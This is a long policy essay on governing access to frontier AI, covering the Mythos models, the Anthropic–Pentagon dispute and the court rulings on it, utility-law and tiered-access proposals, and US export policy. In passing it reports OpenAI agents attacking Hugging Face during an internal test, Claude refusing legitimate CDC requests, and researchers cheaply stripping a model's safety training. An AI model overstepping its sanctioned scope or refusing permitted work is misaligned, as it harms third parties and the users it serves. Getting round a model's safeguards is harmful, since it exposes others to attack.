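Even if AI weakens institutions, that does little to justify special rules for frontier models. A student can skip the assigned reading with a two-year-old model, and an agency can deny claims with a simple scoring program. Limits on who may use Mythos would affect neither. The risk to institutions is a better argument for rules about what courts, schools and newsrooms may hand over to any AI system.

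### The state's role and the companies' authority

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, wrote *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He argues that AI is far more powerful than the next "internet platform technology", and that people who understand this realise the state will have a major role, partly through its national-security agencies. His reason is that markets and lawsuits often deal badly with rare catastrophes. This argument depends on AI being dangerous rather than on it changing any institution, and would apply equally to a nuclear power plant.

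Ball makes the best objection to putting the state in charge. Software companies want to fix the flaws in their products, but governments sometimes keep flaws secret to use them for spying or attacks, so state control of Mythos would give more power to the only legitimate actor with a reason to keep software insecure. Ball would accept some loss of American hacking ability if software companies could use the model to protect their customers. He supports a large role for the state, but he doesn't want it to control who gets the model.

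Others worry more about the companies. In The Indian Express' *iMessage from Claude Mythos*, a professor of global media objects that a private corporation now decides who may have a model that can find flaws in systems the world depends on. By December 2026 Anthropic was also vetting parts of the US government. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that public-sector security teams can get Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud only after passing Anthropic's own verification programme. Sellers of dangerous chemicals check their customers too, but usually because the law requires it. Anthropic runs its check under its own programme, which modestly increases its authority. That increase may not last, because the government can overrule the company's choice of customers, as it did in June.

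There is less evidence that Mythos has taken over people's judgement. The model finds flaws and drafts repairs, but staff who know the system still have to confirm and approve them. Some participants in Anthropic's earlier pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and the company expects checking to become the bottleneck. The consultancy Booz Allen said one analyst had used Mythos Preview to review eight systems, with 138 code repositories, in 12 days, or more than 11 repositories a day. At that pace, an analyst can have little time to think about decisions that are still formally theirs.

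### What Anthropic excluded and what the Pentagon demanded

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a good test of the institutional claim because the two sides disagreed about who decides how the military may use a model. The main public record of the facts is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

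American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the military used a version called Claude Gov, whose usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude.

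In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in either use, according to WFMD. If so, the dispute was over who would set the terms of use, and no planned operation depended on it.

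Amodei's point about surveillance is also a claim about institutions. The law limits what a government may collect, but the cost of reading it has also limited surveillance. Suppose a million people each send 50 messages a day, and an analyst can read 500 a day. Reading everything would take 100,000 analysts. At 100 tokens per message, a model could read the same messages for about $850 a day, based on 5 billion tokens at the $0.17 per million input tokens that developers of translation apps paid in 2025. An unchanged law may therefore permit far more surveillance in practice than legislators expected.

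However, this calculation uses the price of a cheap model. If a cheap model can do the work, a limit in one frontier developer's contract protects people very little. A statute that covers every model would protect them better.

### The designation and the two court rulings

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even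 business unrelated to the military.

In early March the Pentagon formalized the designation under two laws. Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, and the difference in wording mattered a great deal.

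In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it and had given it no proper chance to respond. She also found no reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The day after the Pentagon's formal determination, Under Secretary Emil Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin stressed that the department could choose any supplier, but found that it could not impose penalties this broad.

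A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the 2018 law as requiring no bad motive, while the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought it required malicious intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not touch the model afterwards. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

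The two rulings leave the ban partly in force. A permanent injunction from the California court blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon can still order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. On 20 November, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. That court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

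### Both sides used both descriptions

At the February meeting, Hegseth treated Claude as a commodity when he told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". But he also praised its "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a threat that makes little sense if many other vendors can supply a replacement. Michael's memorandum supporting the designation then described AI models as black boxes that are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". Two of the appeals judges were receptive to this argument. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind, so opacity does not explain why the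 Pentagon excluded Anthropic, though it may be a reason for caution about every supplier.

Anthropic behaved much like an ordinary software vendor. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) points out that sellers of cloud services and business software routinely negotiate acceptable uses. Four technology trade associations supported Anthropic in court, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Yet Anthropic justified its surveillance limit by saying that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible", a reason that would not apply to ordinary business software.

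The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, also used the company's warnings against it. The institute cited Anthropic's statements about the threat from frontier models when it urged the full court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026) in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. Thayer (2026) sets out the institute's own argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the military needs certainty from a supplier its missions depend on. The military loses that certainty, it says, if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

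Buyers of a commodity don't expect the seller to decide how they use it, just as the air force doesn't expect a fuel company to tell it where to fly. But if Claude is interchangeable with its rivals, the Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought one of them, so the commodity description doesn't support the designation. If Claude is hard to replace, Anthropic's terms really do limit the military, and the department has a better reason to resist them. The public also has a better reason to want Congress to set such limits, rather than Anthropic, which nobody elected, or the Pentagon, which would be writing rules for itself.

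### How much an ordinary procurement conflict explains

Much of this could have happened with a different product. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power. Steel is about as close to a commodity as a manufactured product gets, so a struggle for control between a government and its suppliers does not show that they are supplying a new kind of product.

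The appeals court's reasoning may apply well beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the law, as the majority reads it, "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

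The practical outcome was also ordinary, because the customer left. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Seven months is a long time to spend replacing a commodity, but Anthropic's refusal did not give it a veto over military operations. But the government did not find substitutes for everything. The California ruling cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos, weeks after Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

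OpenAI, another supplier, says its Pentagon contracts set similar limits, forbidding the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal as "safety theater", and the details of the contracts may differ in ways that matter. But if the Pentagon could accept such limits from OpenAI, its quarrel with Anthropic was probably more about wording, trust and public criticism than about the principle.

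Refusals that come from training are harder to explain as ordinary procurement than contract terms are, because somebody has to enforce a contract term, while a model can decline a request in the middle of a task. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, although nobody at Anthropic had considered those requests individually. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. Other software can also block a user, but its maker can usually list the conditions in advance, whereas a model's developer learns what it will refuse, and what it can do, only through testing and use.

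The two courts drew different conclusions from this. Lin found that the military tests each model before use and that a deployed model does not change, so the department can find out what it is getting. The appeals majority thought Anthropic's control over training was enough to create a risk. Testing will miss some refusals, so the majority had a point about the technology, whether or not it read the law correctly. A developer's training decisions carry some of its judgement into the institutions that use its models. But this is true of every developer that trains its models to refuse requests, and the Pentagon did not remove this dependence by changing suppliers.

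## From a description of AI to rules on access

The Pentagon could change its supplier, but that did not decide who else may use a frontier model, or on what terms. A rule on access depends on a description of AI, a prediction of what the rule will do, and a judgement about whose losses matter most. People often argue from the description alone, comparing AI to electricity, which everyone gets, or to plutonium, which is not sold in shops.

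### Four combinations of description and rule

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, sees AI as the latest in a series of information technologies and wants people to be free to experiment with it. He calls this "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the principle as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer opposes public ownership, including Senator Sanders's plan for the government to own half of the large AI companies. He argues that competition is how a society discovers which ideas work, and that officials who owned shares in AI companies would end up choosing the firms and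 applications. His principle still allows exceptions. Someone who accepts it and believes OpenAI's tests of Astra could call that model's hacking skills a concrete, near-term threat and argue for restricting them.

Others who think existing law fits AI look to public utility law. In *AI as a Public Utility*, the Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026) points out that this law has covered railways, banks and telegraphs, as well as grain elevators, wharves and blacksmiths who shod horses. Its aims include fair prices, reliable service, equal treatment of similar customers and, often, access for everyone. A farmer with only one grain elevator nearby needs the right to use it at the price his neighbour pays, even though a grain elevator is nothing unusual. On Thierer's reasoning, the farmer would do better to wait for a competitor to build a second one. Sitaraman and Thierer seem to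 disagree more about whether competition will protect AI's customers than about what AI is.

Proposals for tiered access usually start from the premise that the strongest models are different. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, thinks AI's emergent capabilities make it fundamentally unlike earlier technologies and justify limits on what companies may release, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which begins from the claim that AI "is no longer one kind of thing", works out a full scheme with three tiers:

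- "AI for Learning" would be open to anyone, without a name, and often as a download.
- "AI for Exploration" would require registration, with stricter checks as capability rises.
- "Full-Scale Frontier AI" would be available only to vetted organisations, through hosted services that log what they do.

An assessor would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record, then put it in the highest tier that any one rating suggests. A company therefore couldn't get a powerful hacking agent into the lowest tier by calling it a teaching aid.

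The belief that AI is exceptional can also support wider access, because defenders need it too. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, argues that if an attacker has version 5 of a model and the defender has only version 4, one extra flaw found by version 5 is enough to break in. But the article accepts that the very best models may be too dangerous for the public. Dean Ball also thinks AI is exceptional, but he would let software companies use Mythos even if that somewhat weakened American hacking.

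Fear of concentrated power is another reason for wide access. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in 2023 that licensing the most powerful models would hand their power to the few companies and governments allowed to have them. This concern is more serious if one expects AI to become very powerful. But the wide access Howard wants would include attackers, so he has to assume that everyone else can use the same models to defend themselves. Ball's argument assumes much less because it mainly concerns companies with software to repair.

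Data on prices and switching could settle part of the disagreement between Thierer and Sitaraman. It is harder to find out how many attackers would get a restricted model anyway, and how many defenders would use it well if they had it.

### How utility law would apply to chips, cloud and models

Legislators and courts never had a mechanical test for what counts as a utility, but Sitaraman lists features that tend to occur together. A utility supplies an input for many other activities, usually sells a service that buyers cannot trade, and faces limited competition, for example because switching costs are high or because one firm can serve the market most efficiently. A hosted frontier model is an input to other work, and its buyers can't resell the tokens. Downloaded weights fit less well, because anyone with enough chips can host a copy.

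The evidence on competition is mixed. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of business spending on model APIs in 2025. However, OpenAI's share fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later, and water companies do not lose customers that quickly. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a "serial monopoly", in which each leader dominates for only a few months, can still ruin the companies that depend on it. That seems plausible for a start-up built on one model, but less so for a bank that can pay engineers to switch.

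The proposed remedies differ by layer of the industry. Chips are at the bottom, followed by the cloud data centres that run them, the models, and the applications that people use.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest requiring chip designers and manufacturers to serve their customers equally while chips are scarce. Under this rule, Nvidia, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, could not put either company ahead of a rival that had ordered the same chips at the same time. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) also proposes equal treatment, along with subsidies for new chip factories to ease the shortage.

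For the cloud, Narechania and Sitaraman propose a stronger remedy called structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying most goods made by companies they partly owned, so that they would have no reason to favour their own freight. A similar rule would stop Amazon, Google and Microsoft from selling models and applications that compete with those of their cloud customers. The three companies would sell computing power as a commodity, for any use. Such a rule is easier to enforce than equal treatment, because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company is in, rather than compare the speed and price each customer gets. Google would lose whatever it gains from designing Gemini and its data centres together, and nobody knows how large that loss would be. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's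 *Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan that would also designate clouds as critical infrastructure and make it easier to move between them.

Ramzanali and Rajan want a neutrality rule for models, like the net neutrality rules for broadband companies. A provider could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, speed or quality, and its own products would count as customers. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent used an Anthropic model by default. After reports in 2025 that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the start-up's access. Anthropic's executives said they did not want to help their chief competitor, but Anthropic also sells a coding agent. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make the same proposal in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Wheeler is a former head of the Federal Communications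 Commission, which used to write such rules for broadband.

Competition law would probably not have helped Windsurf. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to deal with rival internet providers, so it did not have to treat them as well as it treated its own internet business.

A company with a duty to serve may still limit what it sells and to whom. Railways, for example, must serve all shippers but carry explosives under special rules. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a provider may refuse terrorists and criminal groups, and may slow down identified spammers. Because a vetted hospital and an anonymous account are not similar customers, a neutral provider could also run access tiers if it applied the same checks to every applicant.

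The harder problem is that a developer could use safety as a pretext for refusing access to competitors. If it refuses its best cyber model to a competing security start-up, the start-up can't tell whether the developer is protecting the public or its own sales. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help. Utility law can also restrict access. Narechania and Sitaraman mention that a government could require a licence for every user of a cloud service or model, or make providers liable for what their customers do so that providers screen their customers.

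People who trust competition more than regulators can argue that open-weight models already protect customers. Narechania and Sitaraman expected the rest of the industry to stay too concentrated for that to work, since open models run on the same few companies' chips and clouds. That concentration is a good reason for rules on clouds but a weaker one for rules on everyday models, which many companies now host. The case for a duty to serve is therefore strongest for frontier models, which have the fewest substitutes, but providers also have the best reasons to refuse some customers access to those models.

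### From a privilege to a right

A right of access differs from a supplier's duty to serve because it belongs to the user, who might also claim it against a government. In *Access to Generative AI*, published by Lawfare in November 2026, Ziad Reslan, Kim Malfacini and Kevin Chen consider whether such a right is emerging. They argue that access to a new technology often begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people who lack it can no longer take a meaningful part in society. Most of today's necessities began as luxuries for a wealthy few, and some later became cheap, common and hard to live without.

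Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had already called for a "right to AI" in February and compared AI to railways, electricity and the internet, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Chris Lehane Calls For "Right To AI" For Responsible Innovation*. He has an interest in such a right, because governments that guaranteed access to AI would probably buy a lot of it from OpenAI.

By the Lawfare test, AI is probably still a privilege. Most American firms do not use it yet, and a person can still see a doctor, file a tax return or apply for a job without a chatbot. This could change quickly, for example if public offices began to take questions only through AI agents.

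The scope of the right also matters. When Finland made broadband a legal right in 2010, it set the minimum speed at one megabit per second, far below the fastest connections on sale. A right to AI could similarly guarantee everyone a competent everyday model. People don't need help breaking into a web browser to take part in society, so this right would be compatible with strict limits on hacking functions. It might even be compatible with denying foreign residents a particular frontier model, as the order of June 2026 did, provided they could still get an adequate model elsewhere.

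### Structured access

Access tiers rely on a method that the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane named "structured access" in 2022. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* explains that this means offering a model's capabilities only through an interface that the developer controls. A library does something similar when it lets scholars study a rare manuscript in the reading room but not take it with them.

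The method stops working once the weights are public. MAIAM cites researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's large open models, Llama 2-Chat 70B, with less than $200 of computing.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied structured access to a whole model, Mythos Preview, in what The Indian Express calls a "gated research preview". Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about. People outside the programme could not use it at all, even to draft a letter. This restriction was blunt, but it meant Anthropic did not have to rely on filters to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

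OpenAI restricted only Astra's strongest cyber functions, which it planned to give first to a small group of testers. Anthropic had split Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in a similar way in June. Ordinary users lose much less under this approach, but it depends on imperfect safeguards, which will block some legitimate requests from defenders outside the group.

MAIAM compares three ways to decide who belongs in which tier. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Legislators have more authority, but they act slowly and set coarse thresholds. MAIAM favors an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute. Anthropic and OpenAI both made these decisions themselves in 2026, but a company has commercial reasons to pick large customers and partners. A small hospital may need the most help but has little to offer in return. If it is not picked, it would benefit mainly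 when a participant repaired software that the hospital also uses.

### Regulating companies instead of models

If companies run the access programmes, a government could supervise the companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers, which could be identified by, for example, their annual spending on AI research or computing. It estimates that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. It cites as precedents finance and insurance, where products change too quickly for the law to list them all.

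Their main argument is that models are a bad target for rules. Training compute is a weak guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in a Californian bill of that year. Compute is also hard to count. Two states could disagree on whether to count repeated work twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved version, or on whether the compute one model uses to write training data counts towards the next model's total. A company could also choose its methods to stay below a compute threshold.

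Supervision of the whole company would also cover dangers that arise before any customer has access. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention sabotage by employees and the handling of secret algorithms. Another is the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. No rule about customers could have prevented it, but a rule about how companies contain their tests might have.

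The spending threshold has gaps too. A small firm could train an open-weight model to attack banks for a few million dollars and stay far below the threshold, and a Chinese developer could ignore it. The threshold also doesn't determine who should get access to a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, so a legislature could use their approach only to make developers publish their vetting criteria, or to give auditors the power to check them. The government would then supervise companies based on their size, but deciding which functions to restrict would still require tests of what a model can do.

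### Encryption and nuclear technology

People who think restrictions on AI are futile often compare AI to encryption, while people who favour restrictions compare it to nuclear weapons. The Straits Times sees some resemblance to both.

After academics published modern encryption methods in the 1970s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but anyone abroad who understood the mathematics could write their own program. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a book, which people overseas could scan and run. American companies, meanwhile, sold foreigners weakened encryption with short keys. The government dropped most of the restrictions by 2000, but some software supported the weak keys for years afterward. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many websites and browsers, including some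 used by Americans, into using them.

Nuclear secrecy did not last either. The United States stopped helping Britain's weapons programme after the Second World War, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and cooperation resumed later that decade. Limits on materials worked better, because the plants that make highly enriched uranium and plutonium are expensive and hard to hide. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also promised help with civilian nuclear power to members that gave up the bomb and accepted inspections. Control has been imperfect, since nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but many more could have built them.

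Much of AI resembles encryption. Researchers publish the main methods, and a finished model is a file. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. As with encryption, selling foreigners a weakened version is risky because the recipients may include defenders on whom Americans depend.

Chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Few firms can make the best ones, large data centres are easy to see, and The Straits Times estimates that America has perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe. But manufacturers make chips in huge numbers for innocent purposes, and better software reduces how many a given task requires. Physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb requires, whereas the price of a given AI capability has fallen at least fivefold a year. Controlling chips can therefore slow a rival down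 but cannot permanently keep a fixed capability out of reach.

Hosted access is more like buying electricity from a reactor in another country than like either precedent. The customer gets the benefit but never holds the materials, and the owner can switch off the supply. A government can effectively control a hosted model until somebody publishes an equivalent, and then it faces the problem it had with encryption.

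The Straits Times also compares AI to fighter aircraft. America kept the F-22 for itself and sold its allies the F-35, and it may keep the best AI capabilities, give allies the next best, and let companies sell a weaker model to everyone else. The comparison works for hosted models, but not for models that can be downloaded. It also leaves out that an ally's hospitals would be buying the second-best model to defend themselves against attackers who might have the best.

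### When withholding a model does good

These precedents and the evidence on open-weight models suggest four conditions for a restriction to do lasting good:

1. It can be enforced, which means that the wrong people cannot easily steal the model, borrow an account or trick the safeguards.
2. The substitutes that excluded people can get are clearly worse.
3. Somebody uses the delay to repair the weaknesses that the model could exploit.
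4. The defenders who are shut out lose less than the attackers who are shut out.

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can find and exploit 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. It gives the model only to selected software makers, who together repair 200 flaws a month. Suppose also that open-weight models catch up after four to seven months, as AISI found for cyber tasks, and that attackers can get around the safeguards as soon as the model is on general sale.

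| Model withheld for | Open-weight lag | Attackers get the capability after | Flaws still unrepaired then | Months the restriction continues after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 or 7 months | 3 months | 400 | 0 |
| 12 months | 4 months | 4 months | 200 | 8 |
| 12 months | 7 months | 7 months | 0 | 5 |

The three-month restriction ends before any open model has caught up, so it keeps attackers away for all three months. But that is too short to finish the repairs, and 400 flaws remain unrepaired when the model goes on sale.

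The twelve-month restriction allows more repairs, but it lasts far too long. For its final five to eight months, attackers can download an equivalent model and strip out its safeguards. Defenders can download it too, but many lack the chips and staff to run it and rely on hosted services that refuse hacking requests. In those months the restriction probably hurts defenders more than attackers. It is also rather absurd by the end, because the open models of month 12 match the closed models of months 5 to 8 and are better than the model the developer is still withholding.

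With these numbers, the developer should stop restricting access when the flaws are repaired or an unrestricted substitute appears, whichever comes first. That happens after four months with the shorter lag and after five with the longer one. Checking both conditions every month would be more sensible than announcing an end date in advance, especially since open-weight models may take longer than seven months to match a model like Mythos Preview. A longer lag would justify a longer restriction if the repairs were also slow. But the substitute might be a closed model. If OpenAI had sold GPT-5.6's hacking capabilities to anyone who asked, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview would have lost most of its value within about three months.

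Theft could undo even the short restriction. If a hostile intelligence agency copied the weights after one month, it could spend the next two months attacking organisations that weren't allowed to use the model to find flaws in their own systems. Under the long restriction, those organisations would be exposed for at least three months, until the first open equivalent appeared, and probably for longer if they could not run it.

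Repairs also help only once people install them, and a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. A hospital that takes six months to update its machines gains little from a software maker that finishes its repairs in three months.

Suppose now that the selected companies cannot repair everything, because 400 of the 1,000 flaws are in software whose makers are outside the programme and nobody inside examines it. The participants finish their own 600 repairs after three months. The other 400 flaws remain whether the developer withholds the model for three months or twelve, so admitting the makers of that software to the programme would do more good than the extra nine months.

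## United States policy on access, 2025 to 2026

The developer in this example decides who may use its model. The US government took over part of that decision in 2026, after spending much of 2025 trying to get American AI into as many countries as possible.

### The Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Mondaq's *Reversal Of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules* describes three tiers of countries, with few restrictions on the first, moderate restrictions on the second and heavy restrictions on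 the third. Only 18 countries were in the first tier, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. India, Poland and Switzerland were in the second.

The rule also put an export control on model weights. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (Nikakhtar, 2025) notes that the control applied only to advanced closed models. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, and the rule exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. The exemption was evidently meant to account for substitutes, since there is little point in withholding a model from a foreign company that can download a better one. The control covered copies of the weights but not hosted access, so an engineer in Warsaw could still use a chatbot that ran in Virginia.

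This treated AI somewhat like nuclear material. BIS would ration chips and weights according to how far Washington trusted the country that wanted them.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced under President Trump that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS complained the rule burdened industry, offended trading partners by giving them "second-tier" status, and "stifled American innovation". An exporter worried about lost sales would give the same reasons, and none of them concerns whether a frontier model's weights are dangerous. BIS kept the older controls on selling advanced chips to China.

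### Selling American AI abroad

The Trump administration set out its own approach on 23 July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which contains more than 90 measures. Three officials, including David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in the introduction that the AI race "is America's to win" (reproduced in Chiang). Trump signed three executive orders with the plan, one of which created a programme to export the American "AI technology stack", according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Under the programme, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government helps to sell them abroad.

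Sacks described AI as a contest between products. "There's a global competition now to lead in artificial intelligence," he told reporters that day, according to CIO Dive. The following month he wrote on X that the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores and that their makers kept overtaking one another. He took this as evidence against predictions that one AI would improve itself and leave the others far behind.

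The export programme makes more sense if a country that runs its tax office on American chips and models will find it hard to switch suppliers. If models were interchangeable, it would matter little which country supplied a government's first one, because the government could replace it later. The programme therefore treats AI more as a general-purpose technology with high switching costs than as a commodity.

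The plan also encouraged open-weight models and asked CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, to test frontier models for national security risks. Officials thus already accepted that a model might be dangerous. They proposed tighter enforcement of chip controls but no limits on who could use a model.

### Sacks after Mythos Preview

A few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Dean Ball wrote that senior officials had until then "systematically underrated" the potential for catastrophe from frontier AI. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, said in an interview that models with new and possibly dangerous capabilities could not go to the public as soon as they were ready. Ball understood him to want a staggered release, presumably with some role for the government.

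The administration was already treating models differently according to what they could do. It asked Anthropic not to give Mythos Preview to anyone outside the small group that had it, but did not object when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading models were all similar.

Sacks had not become a supporter of regulation, however. Trump was due to sign a broad order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but he called it off after technology executives had already gathered at the White House, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). He said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other industry figures, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The episode suggests that Sacks had changed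 his view of the models more than his view of government regulation. These positions are compatible, since one can want to delay a model like Mythos Preview and still oppose a rule for every developer.

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, Trump signed the narrower order, Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of frontier models before release. Besides the 30 days of early government access, the text published by the White House includes a good deal about who should get the models next.

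Under the order, the government can work with a developer to choose the "trusted partners" that receive a model before everyone else. Trump also told agencies to help critical organisations get better cyber defences, including frontier models "where appropriate". His examples were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which a company choosing its own partners might well overlook. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would divide the work of scanning software for flaws, check the findings and decide which repairs were most urgent.

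The order therefore treats a frontier model as both a danger and a defensive tool, and the clearinghouse was a sensible way to help defenders use their head start to fix flaws. The review framework was due within 60 days, by 1 August.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The company said it had tested the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations. The next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

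Two days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick also threatened criminal penalties. Permanent residents of the United States did not count as foreign persons, but engineers on work visas did, including those who worked for Anthropic.

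Accounts of the hours before the letter differ. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. The Council adds that Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the security concern. Both accounts may be accurate, since officials could have spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate without giving it written evidence.

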